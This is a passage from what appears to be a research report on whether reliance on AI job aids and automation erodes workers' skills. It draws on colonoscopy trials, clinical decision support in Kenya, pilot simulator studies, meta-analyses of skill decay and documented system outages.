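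Another objection is that other measures of the doctors' work didn't clearly decline, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This is only partly persuasive. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance but was about as large, at a fifth, as the decline in the main detection rate. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, support the objection better. The doctors found them about as often as before (0.062 per procedure, then 0.063), although they are rare enough that a modest change would be hard to detect.

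Even if the aid did cause the fall, "deskilling" may not be the right word. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought their habits might have changed. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can count on the aid to spot polyps put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing hidden folds of the bowel. That would be sensible with the aid running, but on days without it, neither the doctor nor the aid would be watching each frame closely.

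Budzyń and colleagues called the work "hypothesis-generating" when they replied to such letters. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also treats it as an early signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics, seven of them relatively inexperienced, performed 5,013 procedures, first without an AI aid, then with one, then without it again. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something after using the aid than before, and the range in brackets gives the values that fit the data reasonably well.

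| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000, and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by the doctor |
| The aid during the second count | Still in use for other patients | Gone |
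| Found something, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The aid did help the inexperienced group while it was on, when they found polyps in 39.5% of patients. Judging by the odds ratio of 1.03, they seem to have kept almost none of that gain, although their later rate of 36.3% would suggest they kept about half.

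The difference comes from who did the procedures. Three of the seven had the lowest detection rates from the start. They did 299 of the group's 678 procedures in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last (17, 25 and 14 each). With the weakest members mostly absent, the group's average would have risen even if nobody had changed. The other four went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The three weakest fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but on so few procedures that the drop could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about the people an employer would worry about most.

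The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases. They might have improved over that time without any aid, in which case a flat result could hide some learning that they missed. Neither country had a group of similar doctors who never used the aid, so the data can't show whether this happened.

The two studies disagree less about experienced doctors than the headlines suggest. The Norwegian figures are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the main Polish estimate, but both countries' figures are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two odds ratios is just small enough to be due to chance. A moderate loss in both countries would fit all the data, and so would a real loss in Poland and none in Norway.

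The Norwegian doctors may also have been less affected by losing the aid because they relied on it less. The experienced ones found polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had the aid and 26.7% with it, so it wasn't helping them. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and may not have wanted its help.

The choice of measure also matters. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and critics of these aids say that most of the extra polyps the aids find are small. If the Polish doctors were overlooking small adenomas but still finding the dangerous ones, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same change.

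Pedersen and colleagues emphasize timing most. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On average, the experienced Norwegian doctors' last-phase procedures took place about four months after those with the aid, and the inexperienced doctors' about six. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the aid is gone. This offers limited reassurance to employers planning for outages, because workers in an outage have just been using the aid and expect it back soon, much like the Polish doctors.

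A Japanese study makes the explanation less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had an aid. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the aid, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 procedures. If the doctors worked in both kinds of room, they alternated much as the Polish doctors did, and for far longer. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years of ordinary experience could have made up for any loss of skill.

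An employer who repeats these studies is unlikely to learn much about individual workers. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three had higher detection rates at the end and three had lower ones. With 100 procedures before and 100 after, chance alone can move one person's detection rate of about 30% by around 13 percentage points in either direction. A fair test of one technician's fault-finding would need more repairs than she is likely to do without help in a year, so testing a whole branch is more realistic.

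### Clinicians who write first and see advice second

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. When a clinician finishes typing in one part of the patient's record, the tool reviews it and shows green, yellow or red. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before going on. Because the tool comments on finished work, it leaves a record of what clinicians do before they see its advice.

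Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. As in the other studies, these results measure performance with the aid. The share of visits in which the clinician's first version drew a red alert is more relevant to fallback competence. In the group with the tool, it fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes without being prompted.

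If they are right, the tool did not make clinicians careless, at least about the things it checks, even though they could have relied on it to catch their mistakes. It probably helps that clinicians always make their own attempt first, and that a red alert is annoying enough to give them a reason to avoid the next one.

The drop could have other causes, though. Training or a change in the season's illnesses would also affect colleagues without the tool, so the drop counts as learning only to the extent that those colleagues improved less over the same months. Penda also kept adjusting the tool early in the study. In testing, the developers had made it more lenient about gaps in a patient's history because it was raising too many red alerts. Any further change like that would reduce the alerts even if no one's work improved.

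Clinicians may also have learned to write records that pass the tool's checks. The tool marks a record red if it lacks vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. A clinician who now always enters them may be examining patients more carefully, or may only be recording signs she already checked. Both changes are useful, but only more careful examination would help a patient when the system is down. Several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, and others work for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Outside physicians could grade first drafts from the start and end of the study to check whether care had improved as well as record-keeping.

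### What people notice about their own dependence

Numbers like these are available only for work with countable results. In cancer radiotherapy, an oncologist, a physicist and a dosimetrist (who works out how to deliver the dose) build each treatment plan together. If an aid weakens one person's judgement, the other two may compensate, and the final plan may look as good as before. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan and colleagues followed clinicians at one hospital for a year as they used an AI planning system, paying particular attention to skill erosion.

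The study relied mainly on qualitative methods, which suit questions about how habits shift, such as who stops checking what and when people begin to notice. These methods can't measure the rate of skill loss or separate the aid's effect from that of other events at the hospital that year. The subtitle calls the harms of interest "asymptomatic". If that is accurate, they will be hard to find by asking workers about them.

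Surveys that ask workers whether they have become dependent on AI, or managers whether skills are slipping, can only detect changes that people notice. Each doctor in Poland did about 34 unaided procedures in the three months after the aid arrived. If the whole fall of six percentage points was real, each found adenomas in about two fewer patients. No doctor would notice so small a change, especially since doctors don't see the adenomas they miss. Managers are no better placed to notice, because the results they see come mostly from days when the aid is working.

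People can also report a dependence that wouldn't show up in a test. "I couldn't do my job without it" may mean that the worker no longer knows how, that she would be slower, or that the company has thrown out the manuals. Each meaning calls for a different response from the employer. A worker who has just read about AI and skill loss may be quicker to say that she has lost skills.

Clinicians' satisfaction with an AI aid is also a poor guide to how much it helps patients. Every clinician with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said that it had improved the quality of care, and 75% called the effect substantial. When Penda rang patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians may well have been right about the quality of care, since the reviewing physicians did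 find fewer errors.

Surveys that ask about particular occasions are better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes one in which Lee and colleagues had 319 knowledge workers describe 936 real uses of generative AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking of their own. But the same people supplied both answers, and someone who trusts a tool because it is good at a task has less to think critically about. Neither these respondents nor the "frontline" staff in BCG's 2026 survey were frontline workers in the sense used here, so their answers can't stand in for those of mechanics or nurses.

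Surveys are still useful for deciding where to test. They can reveal aids that the employer never provided, like the assistant on Gene Walinski's phone at Home Depot, and tasks that workers no longer attempt alone. Asking a technician when she last diagnosed a machine without the assistant is a better way to identify those tasks than asking whether she still could.

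## Skill loss among pilots and plant operators

The longest of those field studies followed workers for a few years, but airline pilots and process plant operators have worked with reliable automation for decades, so a slow loss of skill has had time to develop.

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand. They left on the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. They hadn't selected its approach mode, so it never prompted them to descend. They noticed, switched it off and carried on. The error was small and they had room to correct it, but the pilot couldn't hold the approach steady, and the aircraft landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate and a significant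 cause.

The crew made an omission error, and then the pilot couldn't manage without the aid. But an accident report can't show whether he had lost the skill or never had much of it. Researchers test what pilots can still do by putting them in simulators and switching the automation off.

### Sixteen pilots with the automation off

A full flight simulator reproduces the cockpit and motion of one type of aircraft and records the simulated flight path. Researchers can count the errors that exceed a set limit, average the distance from the correct path, or ask an examiner for a grade. Ebbatson also measured how much pilots moved the controls, because those with more hand-flying experience tend to hold the same path with less movement. A pilot who is out of practice may stay on course by moving the controls more, which the flight path alone wouldn't show.

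In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand using only the basic instruments. The second pilot in the cockpit, who was working with the researchers, carried out orders but gave no advice.

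The 16 pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills. When they approached the runway without the flight director, only one strayed seriously to the side and two strayed from the descent path. All of them had learned to fly this way early in their training, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

The exception was the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away with a lot to do at once. With the flight director, pilots were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed on 2 of 32 occasions. Without it, they were that far off on 12 of 32. (One sentence in the paper has these the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

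The flight director is the cockpit system most like an AI job aid, because it displays instructions for the pilot to carry out. Eleven of the pilots practiced by hand-flying with it switched on. Casner and colleagues conclude this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot sharp at reading the instruments. The rental-yard technician who follows her AI assistant's steps every day may likewise be getting less practice than she appears to.

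The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. All had trained thoroughly with beacons, but none had practised since. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. The serious errors came later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read a descent aloud from the chart and then did not descend. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the approach, and three went below the minimum height.

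Finally, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Compared other instruments | Worked out the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
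| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly everyone noticed something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters left their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. In the third failure, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

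None of these pilots had taken the same test years earlier, so the evidence that they had got worse is indirect. It is fairly persuasive for the beacons, which all 16 had once trained on, but weaker for the failures, because even a pilot in full practice might struggle when every airspeed reading is wrong.

Casner and colleagues also describe an older experiment with a proper before-and-after test. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying, and tested them again four months later. The pilots' hand-and-eye skills had lasted surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and recognising abnormal situations. The two studies have different weaknesses but reach similar conclusions.

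Attention may help explain who keeps these mental skills. An experimenter asked the 747 pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they had to do it themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

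Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but a pilot who was tired on the day of the study would also drift off and make mistakes. The researchers saw each pilot on only one day, so the results can't show how years of paying attention would affect a pilot's skills.

### Recent practice and long-haul flying

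Ebbatson tested 66 pilots from a British low-fare airline on a harder hand-flying task. They flew on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot or flight director, and had to abandon the landing at the last moment. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weak, meaning their flying was not necessarily dangerous but did not set a good example. All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so they had recent practice and probably flew better than they would have on an ordinary day.

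The pilots' total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, were unrelated to any measure of how well they flew. However, those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month tended to keep a steadier speed (a correlation of 0.44). Poor speed control is a factor in many accidents that investigators attribute to weak manual flying.

Ebbatson tested recent practice for links with 74 measures, and 12 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the weaker links are probably not real. The link with speed is one of the strongest. Even a real link may exist because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often, rather than because practice improves their flying.

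Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots partly solves that problem, because pilots' schedules largely determine how many landings they make. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The researchers chose nearly all of the pilots at random, because volunteers for such tests tend to do well. In the previous 30 days, the captains had made an average of 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6.

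The autopilot failed shortly before landing, and the pilots had to finish the approach by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits that apply in a licence test, even though both groups attended four simulator sessions a year.

The captains were also 20 years older on average than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand.

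In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann separated some of these explanations. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots, grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (long-haul or short-haul). Long-haul flying was the strongest predictor of inaccurate flying, ahead of rank. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total experience or time since flight school.

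This seems to conflict with the result for the 747 pilots, whose hand-flying skills had mostly held up. The most likely reason is that Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a course needle pushed to the end of its scale, while the other researchers measured small deviations. A pilot can become much less precise before making an error that large. The 747 pilots were also volunteers.

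Pilots seem roughly aware that they are losing skill. 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. They may still underestimate the loss, since Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their skills higher than their simulator flying justified.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Even long-haul captains land a few times a month, so they still get some practice at landing. For skills that people stop using completely, the standard source is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces their findings and repeats the analysis with studies from the same period, but only for tasks that involve movement.

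The table gives the average loss in standard deviations. A loss of 1 would take someone from the middle of a newly trained group to about the 16th percentile. The number of results behind each figure is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, accuracy in tasks with movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days (Tatel: 7 or less) | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
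| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The uneven figures must come from differences between the studies, since people don't recover a skill by going another month without practice. Researchers tested different tasks at different intervals, and few waited longer than three months. Losses tend to be larger after longer gaps, but neither column shows how skill declines over time in any one job.

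The columns differ most in the first week, possibly because Arthur and colleagues included purely mental tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and Tatel did not. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The two analyses also drew on different sets of studies, which may explain some of the difference.

Arthur and colleagues also compared closed tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a clear end (such as taking a rifle apart), with open tasks, which need continuous adjustment (such as keeping a sight on a moving target). They found a greater loss for open tasks (1.04) than for closed ones (0.71), the opposite of what earlier reviewers had concluded. Arthur and colleagues suspected that this was only because most of the open tasks in their data were also mental ones.

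Later results mostly support that suspicion. Wang and colleagues found slightly larger losses for closed tasks (0.44 against 0.30). Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but a faster decline for closed tasks when researchers scored speed and accuracy together. A technician is therefore unlikely to remember a repair procedure just because its steps never change.

The most complete figures are in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports. When skills went unused, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. This could leave a worker quick but inaccurate, although Tatel's version of the analysis couldn't reliably distinguish the two monthly rates.

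These averages are a poor basis for setting a retraining date. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses. Skills from real jobs and sports faded more slowly than those from laboratory tasks, and occasional chances to perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy. Wang's meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

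People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early researchers who experimented on themselves. One of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then practised again for 11 days. These researchers typically couldn't match their old performance at the first attempt, but they got back to it in less time than they had first needed to reach it. A technician who has lost a skill might therefore recover some of it within the first few days of a week-long outage, while a colleague who never had it would be learning it for the first time.

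### Starting up a simulated plant

Process plants normally keep running, so operators rarely have to start one up. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, used the start-up task to study how quickly people forget a procedure. In three experiments, engineering students learned to start a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters at the right moments, in a sequence of 13 steps or more. Training took two hours and ended with four attempts without the manual.

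Some of the students then had no further practice. Two weeks after training, they started the plant again, still without the manual. The table gives their average output of purified gas and the share of possible mistakes that they made.

| Version of the task | Output, best attempt in training | Output, first attempt two weeks later | Mistakes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 litres | 83 litres | 11%, then 53% |
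| Last steps depend on the plant's temperature | 396 litres | 19 litres | 25%, then 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 490 litres | 44 litres | 27%, then 64% |

Output fell by between 75% and 95%, but this exaggerates how much the students had forgotten. Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts in training with a single attempt later, and one wrong valve can spoil a whole start-up. The number of mistakes is a fairer measure, and it also rose steeply. The first attempt is still the relevant one for an employer, because operators can't do practice runs first during an outage.

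These students had only two hours of training, and an operator with years of experience would surely remember more. The students are more like a new employee who spends a morning learning what to do when the assistant is down and then doesn't use that training for weeks. This evidence suggests she could forget much of it within two weeks unless she has a manual to hand.

### How far the comparison with other workers goes

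An AI job aid could be worse for skill than an autopilot in one respect. An autopilot takes over both the handling of the aircraft and some of the thinking, while the technician's AI assistant takes over mainly the thinking. Evidence from the 747 pilots, the pilots who stopped flying in 1971 and Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that mental skills fade sooner than physical ones. This is probably the most useful lesson other employers can take from aviation.

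The rates of skill loss are much harder to apply to frontline workers. Airlines select their pilots, train them to a set standard and send them back to the simulator every year. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots had mastered the skills, and that a change in early training might invalidate those findings. Many frontline workers have an AI aid from the start of a job and may never learn to work without it, as Bainbridge feared for later generations of plant operators.

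High turnover makes this more likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite turnover of 60% a year for contact centres. At that rate, if all agents were equally likely to leave, only 16% of those who were there before an aid arrived would remain after two years, and about 6% after three. The real shares may be higher, because newcomers probably leave sooner than experienced agents. Never-skilling soon matters more than deskilling there, because few people have an old skill to lose. Deskilling remains a concern among mechanics or nurses who stay in the job for decades.

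An airline can also tell when a pilot's manual flying has got worse, because the licence test sets a standard for flying without the automation. Few call centres or shops have anything similar. If a manager has never tested staff without the aid, a poor result during an outage could mean that the staff have lost a skill, that they never learned it, or that the work was always done this badly.

In other ways, the pilots' results are too pessimistic a guide to workers who use AI aids. A technician can tag the machine and ring a colleague, while a pilot can't stop in mid-air to look something up. Current AI aids also fail more often than an autopilot, so workers get some unplanned practice, as the call-centre agents did. Some of the long-haul captains, by contrast, had flown automated aircraft for most of a 25-year career and landed less than once a week.

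## What frontline workers did when systems went down

Unlike the pilots in the simulators, who expected something to go wrong and had no passengers waiting, workers in a real outage are unprepared and still have work coming in. Most documented outages, however, involve records, ordering or check-in systems, and few published accounts describe frontline staff who lost an AI job aid.

A records system holds facts that nobody could know by heart, such as which drugs a patient is allergic to. An AI job aid mostly supplies advice, which the worker may already know or be able to find in a manual. Losing a records system is therefore usually worse than losing an aid, and it reveals less about the worker's own skill. The effects on the workplace should be similar, with everyone losing the tool at once, working more slowly by the old method, and taking their questions to the few people who remember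 it.

The systems can also fail together. For instance, Penda Health's AI Consult reads the electronic record, so it doesn't work when the record is down.

### Five outages

| Outage | What failed | For how long | What staff fell back on | What slowed or stopped | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascension, American hospitals, May 2024 | Patient records, ordering of tests and drugs, some phones | About five weeks for records | Paper charts and orders | Ambulance arrivals, non-urgent procedures | Staff accounts of errors and near misses |
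| CrowdStrike, worldwide, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Under six hours for most of the hospital services that failed | Paper records, handwritten prescriptions | Hospital visits, GP appointments, flights | Lost services at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals |
| Marks & Spencer, Britain, April 2025 | Online orders, stock systems | 46 days for online orders | Handling stock manually | Online sales, deliveries of food to shops | About £300 million in lost profit, by the company's first estimate |
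| Collins Aerospace, European airports, September 2025 | Shared check-in and baggage software | Several days | Handwritten tags, laptops | Check-in, departures | Delayed and cancelled flights |
| Microsoft, worldwide, November 2026 | Email, Teams, the AI assistant Copilot | About 24 hours | Phones and other channels | Messages between pharmacies, GP practices and patients | Counts of user complaints |

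Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 140 hospitals, discovered a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 and had restored electronic records everywhere by 14 June. KFF Health News and Michigan Public interviewed more than a dozen of its doctors and nurses. An intensive-care nurse in Wichita said she had nearly given a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she couldn't scan it as usual. Another Wichita nurse nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing.

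Both nurses still knew how to give a drug, but the attack had disabled the scanner check that normally compares the drug with the patient's orders and warns the nurse if they don't match. Press interviews like these miss errors that nobody noticed, such as when a nurse gives the wrong drug without realising it.

Better figures exist for earlier attacks. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ransomware raised the death rate from about 3% to about 4% among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began. That is a large increase, but it doesn't show whether the cause was late test results, missing histories or unfamiliar paper orders.

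Some of the harm occurs at other hospitals. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two San Diego emergency departments during a 2021 ransomware attack on a neighbouring health system. The number of patients who left the two departments without being seen rose from 158 to 360. A hospital may therefore appear to be coping well because it is sending its ambulances to a neighbour.

Hospitals still respond in much the same way. In October 2026, a small Nebraska hospital moved to paper and diverted critical patients but kept its emergency room open (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*). The University of New Mexico Health System redirected ambulances the same month (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients*). In November, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire also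 redirected ambulances and postponed elective care (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). Some elective surgery there was still on hold after a week-long outage (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident*).

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues later used internet scans to see which American hospitals' online services had gone offline that day. They found 1,098 lost services, of which 239 dealt directly with patients. CrowdStrike rejected the study, objecting that the researchers hadn't verified that the hospitals were running its software. Even if the update caused all of those losses, the scans couldn't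 show what nurses did next or whether any patient was harmed.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the same update, far more than its rivals. Its main difficulty was that the software for matching crews to flights couldn't catch up with the changes. The pilots could still fly, but the airline couldn't get them to the right aircraft.

Marks & Spencer's shops stayed open after the attack. Staff moved stock by manual processes, which the company said increased waste and logistics costs, and some food shelves had gaps. The company took no orders through its website for 46 days. In the half-year that included the attack, food sales still grew, while online sales of fashion, home and beauty products fell by more than 40%. The lost profit is a poor measure of how well shop staff coped, because manual work could keep the shops running but could not replace the website.

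Collins Aerospace makes software that lets several airlines share the same check-in desks. After ransomware disabled it on the night of 19 September 2025, the company said that airlines could reduce the impact by checking passengers in manually. This worked for individual passengers but couldn't keep a whole airport running normally. Three days later the software still wasn't ready, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the day's 276 departures. British Airways reportedly ran much as normal at Heathrow because it had a backup system, and its check-in staff were probably no more skilled than those of other airlines.

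The Microsoft outage began on Thursday 12 November 2026. It lasted 24 hours, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). More than 140,000 people in 74 countries reported problems, according to Stevenson's *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce* (2026). In Britain, the outage affected GPs, pharmacies and ambulance services, and many asked patients not to contact them by email but to use other means, according to Lowden and Pye's *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (2026). Marshall's *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (2026) reports that pharmacies couldn't get into the NHS email system, which made it harder to reach GP practices.

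This outage comes closest to the loss of an AI job aid, because users also reported that Copilot was down. Lowden and Pye add that NHS England agreed this year to provide Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff. If those staff come to rely on it, a similar failure would take away both the assistant and the easiest way to message a colleague instead.

### Staff who had never used the paper method

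Paper is a good fallback only for people who know how to use it. Nearly every American hospital had electronic records by the mid-2010s, so many of Ascension's younger nurses had presumably never run a ward on paper. Any trouble they had with it was due to never having learned the skill ("never-skilling"), not to having lost it.

The most direct evidence comes from Romania. In February 2024, attackers spread ransomware through a widely used medical program, and the authorities told more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet. *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper* (Tidy, 2026) reports that staff at one Bucharest hospital registered patients offline, asked the laboratory for results on paper and kept records in Excel. Some doctors said it helped that Romania had switched to digital systems relatively recently.

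If the doctors are right that staff coped because they remembered working on paper, hospitals that went digital long ago will find the switch back to paper harder. But this is an impression from doctors who had coped, and they had no other country's hospitals to compare with their own. A recently digitised hospital may also still have printed forms, filing cabinets and a clerk who knows where everything goes. These would help even a newcomer who had never seen a paper chart, so the doctors' remark doesn't show that staff memories made the difference.

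A better test would compare recently recruited nurses on the same wards during the same outage, some of whom had trained at hospitals that still used paper. These recruits would be about equally experienced, whereas among all nurses, those who had worked on paper would also be older and more experienced, which would confound the result.

### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed 3.72 million problem reports that US users of AI and cloud services made on the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It called a day a "high-signal disruption day" for a service if the number of reports was more than ten times that service's median for the whole period. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according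 to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

The measure counts complaints, which increase with the number of users as well as the number of faults, so the increase doesn't mean that AI services became eight times less reliable in a year. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. It had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, as more people started using it. The quiet months make up about 41% of the period, so Claude's median is probably close to the number of reports on one of its quieter days since mid-July. As its use kept growing, a fault that would once have produced a handful of complaints could put a day over the threshold.

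ChatGPT, by contrast, had only 2 of the 51 days, but it had four of the five days with the most reports, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000. A service with many users gets plenty of complaints on an ordinary day, so only a very big fault produces ten times as many. Without Claude, the total for the first quarter of 2026 is 12, still at least twice the total for the same three services a year earlier. Disruption seems to have increased, but probably by much less than the headline figures.

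An employer also needs to know how long each failure lasted, because a 20-minute fault can count the same as one that lasts all day. Downdetector's users mostly complain about the public apps, but a company's own job aid often reaches the model through a separate connection. The aid may keep working while the public app is down, or a fault in the company's login system may stop the aid while the public app still works.

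Several AI services can also fail at once, as happened on 3 September 2026. One reason is that they share suppliers. Ookla cites failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in October 2025 that AI users quickly noticed. During the November 2026 outage, OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems connecting to Microsoft's office software, according to CBS News' *Microsoft battling major worldwide outage* (2026). An assistant can then be running normally but unable to open a user's company documents. A second assistant is a useful backup only if it doesn't depend on the same suppliers as the first.

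The skills of the engineers who maintain the systems may matter too. In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney suggest that companies that cut engineers to save money have lost the unwritten knowledge needed to maintain their older systems. If so, frontline workers could be left without their tools for longer, however well they have kept up their own skills. Hanna and Muldowney don't claim to know whether AI contributed to November's failures.

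### People who gave up AI on purpose

Outage reports seldom describe one person's day in detail. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides that detail for ten frequent users in South Korea, who agreed to go without language models for four working days. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

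Participants put tasks off until the study was over, or gave up on them. One stopped polishing her English emails and decided they didn't have to be perfect. Participants often misjudged how long a job would take because they hadn't realised how much the AI had been speeding them up. Several didn't like asking other people for help, and one was afraid of seeming like someone who asks questions he could have looked up. The participants eventually did ask others, and two found them more helpful than the AI.

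An undergraduate in the study said that she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She was describing never-skilling, in which someone relies on a tool from the start and never learns to do the work without it. She added that she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. In any planned withdrawal, people who know the dates can schedule their hardest work for other times, so a surprise outage would probably have gone worse.

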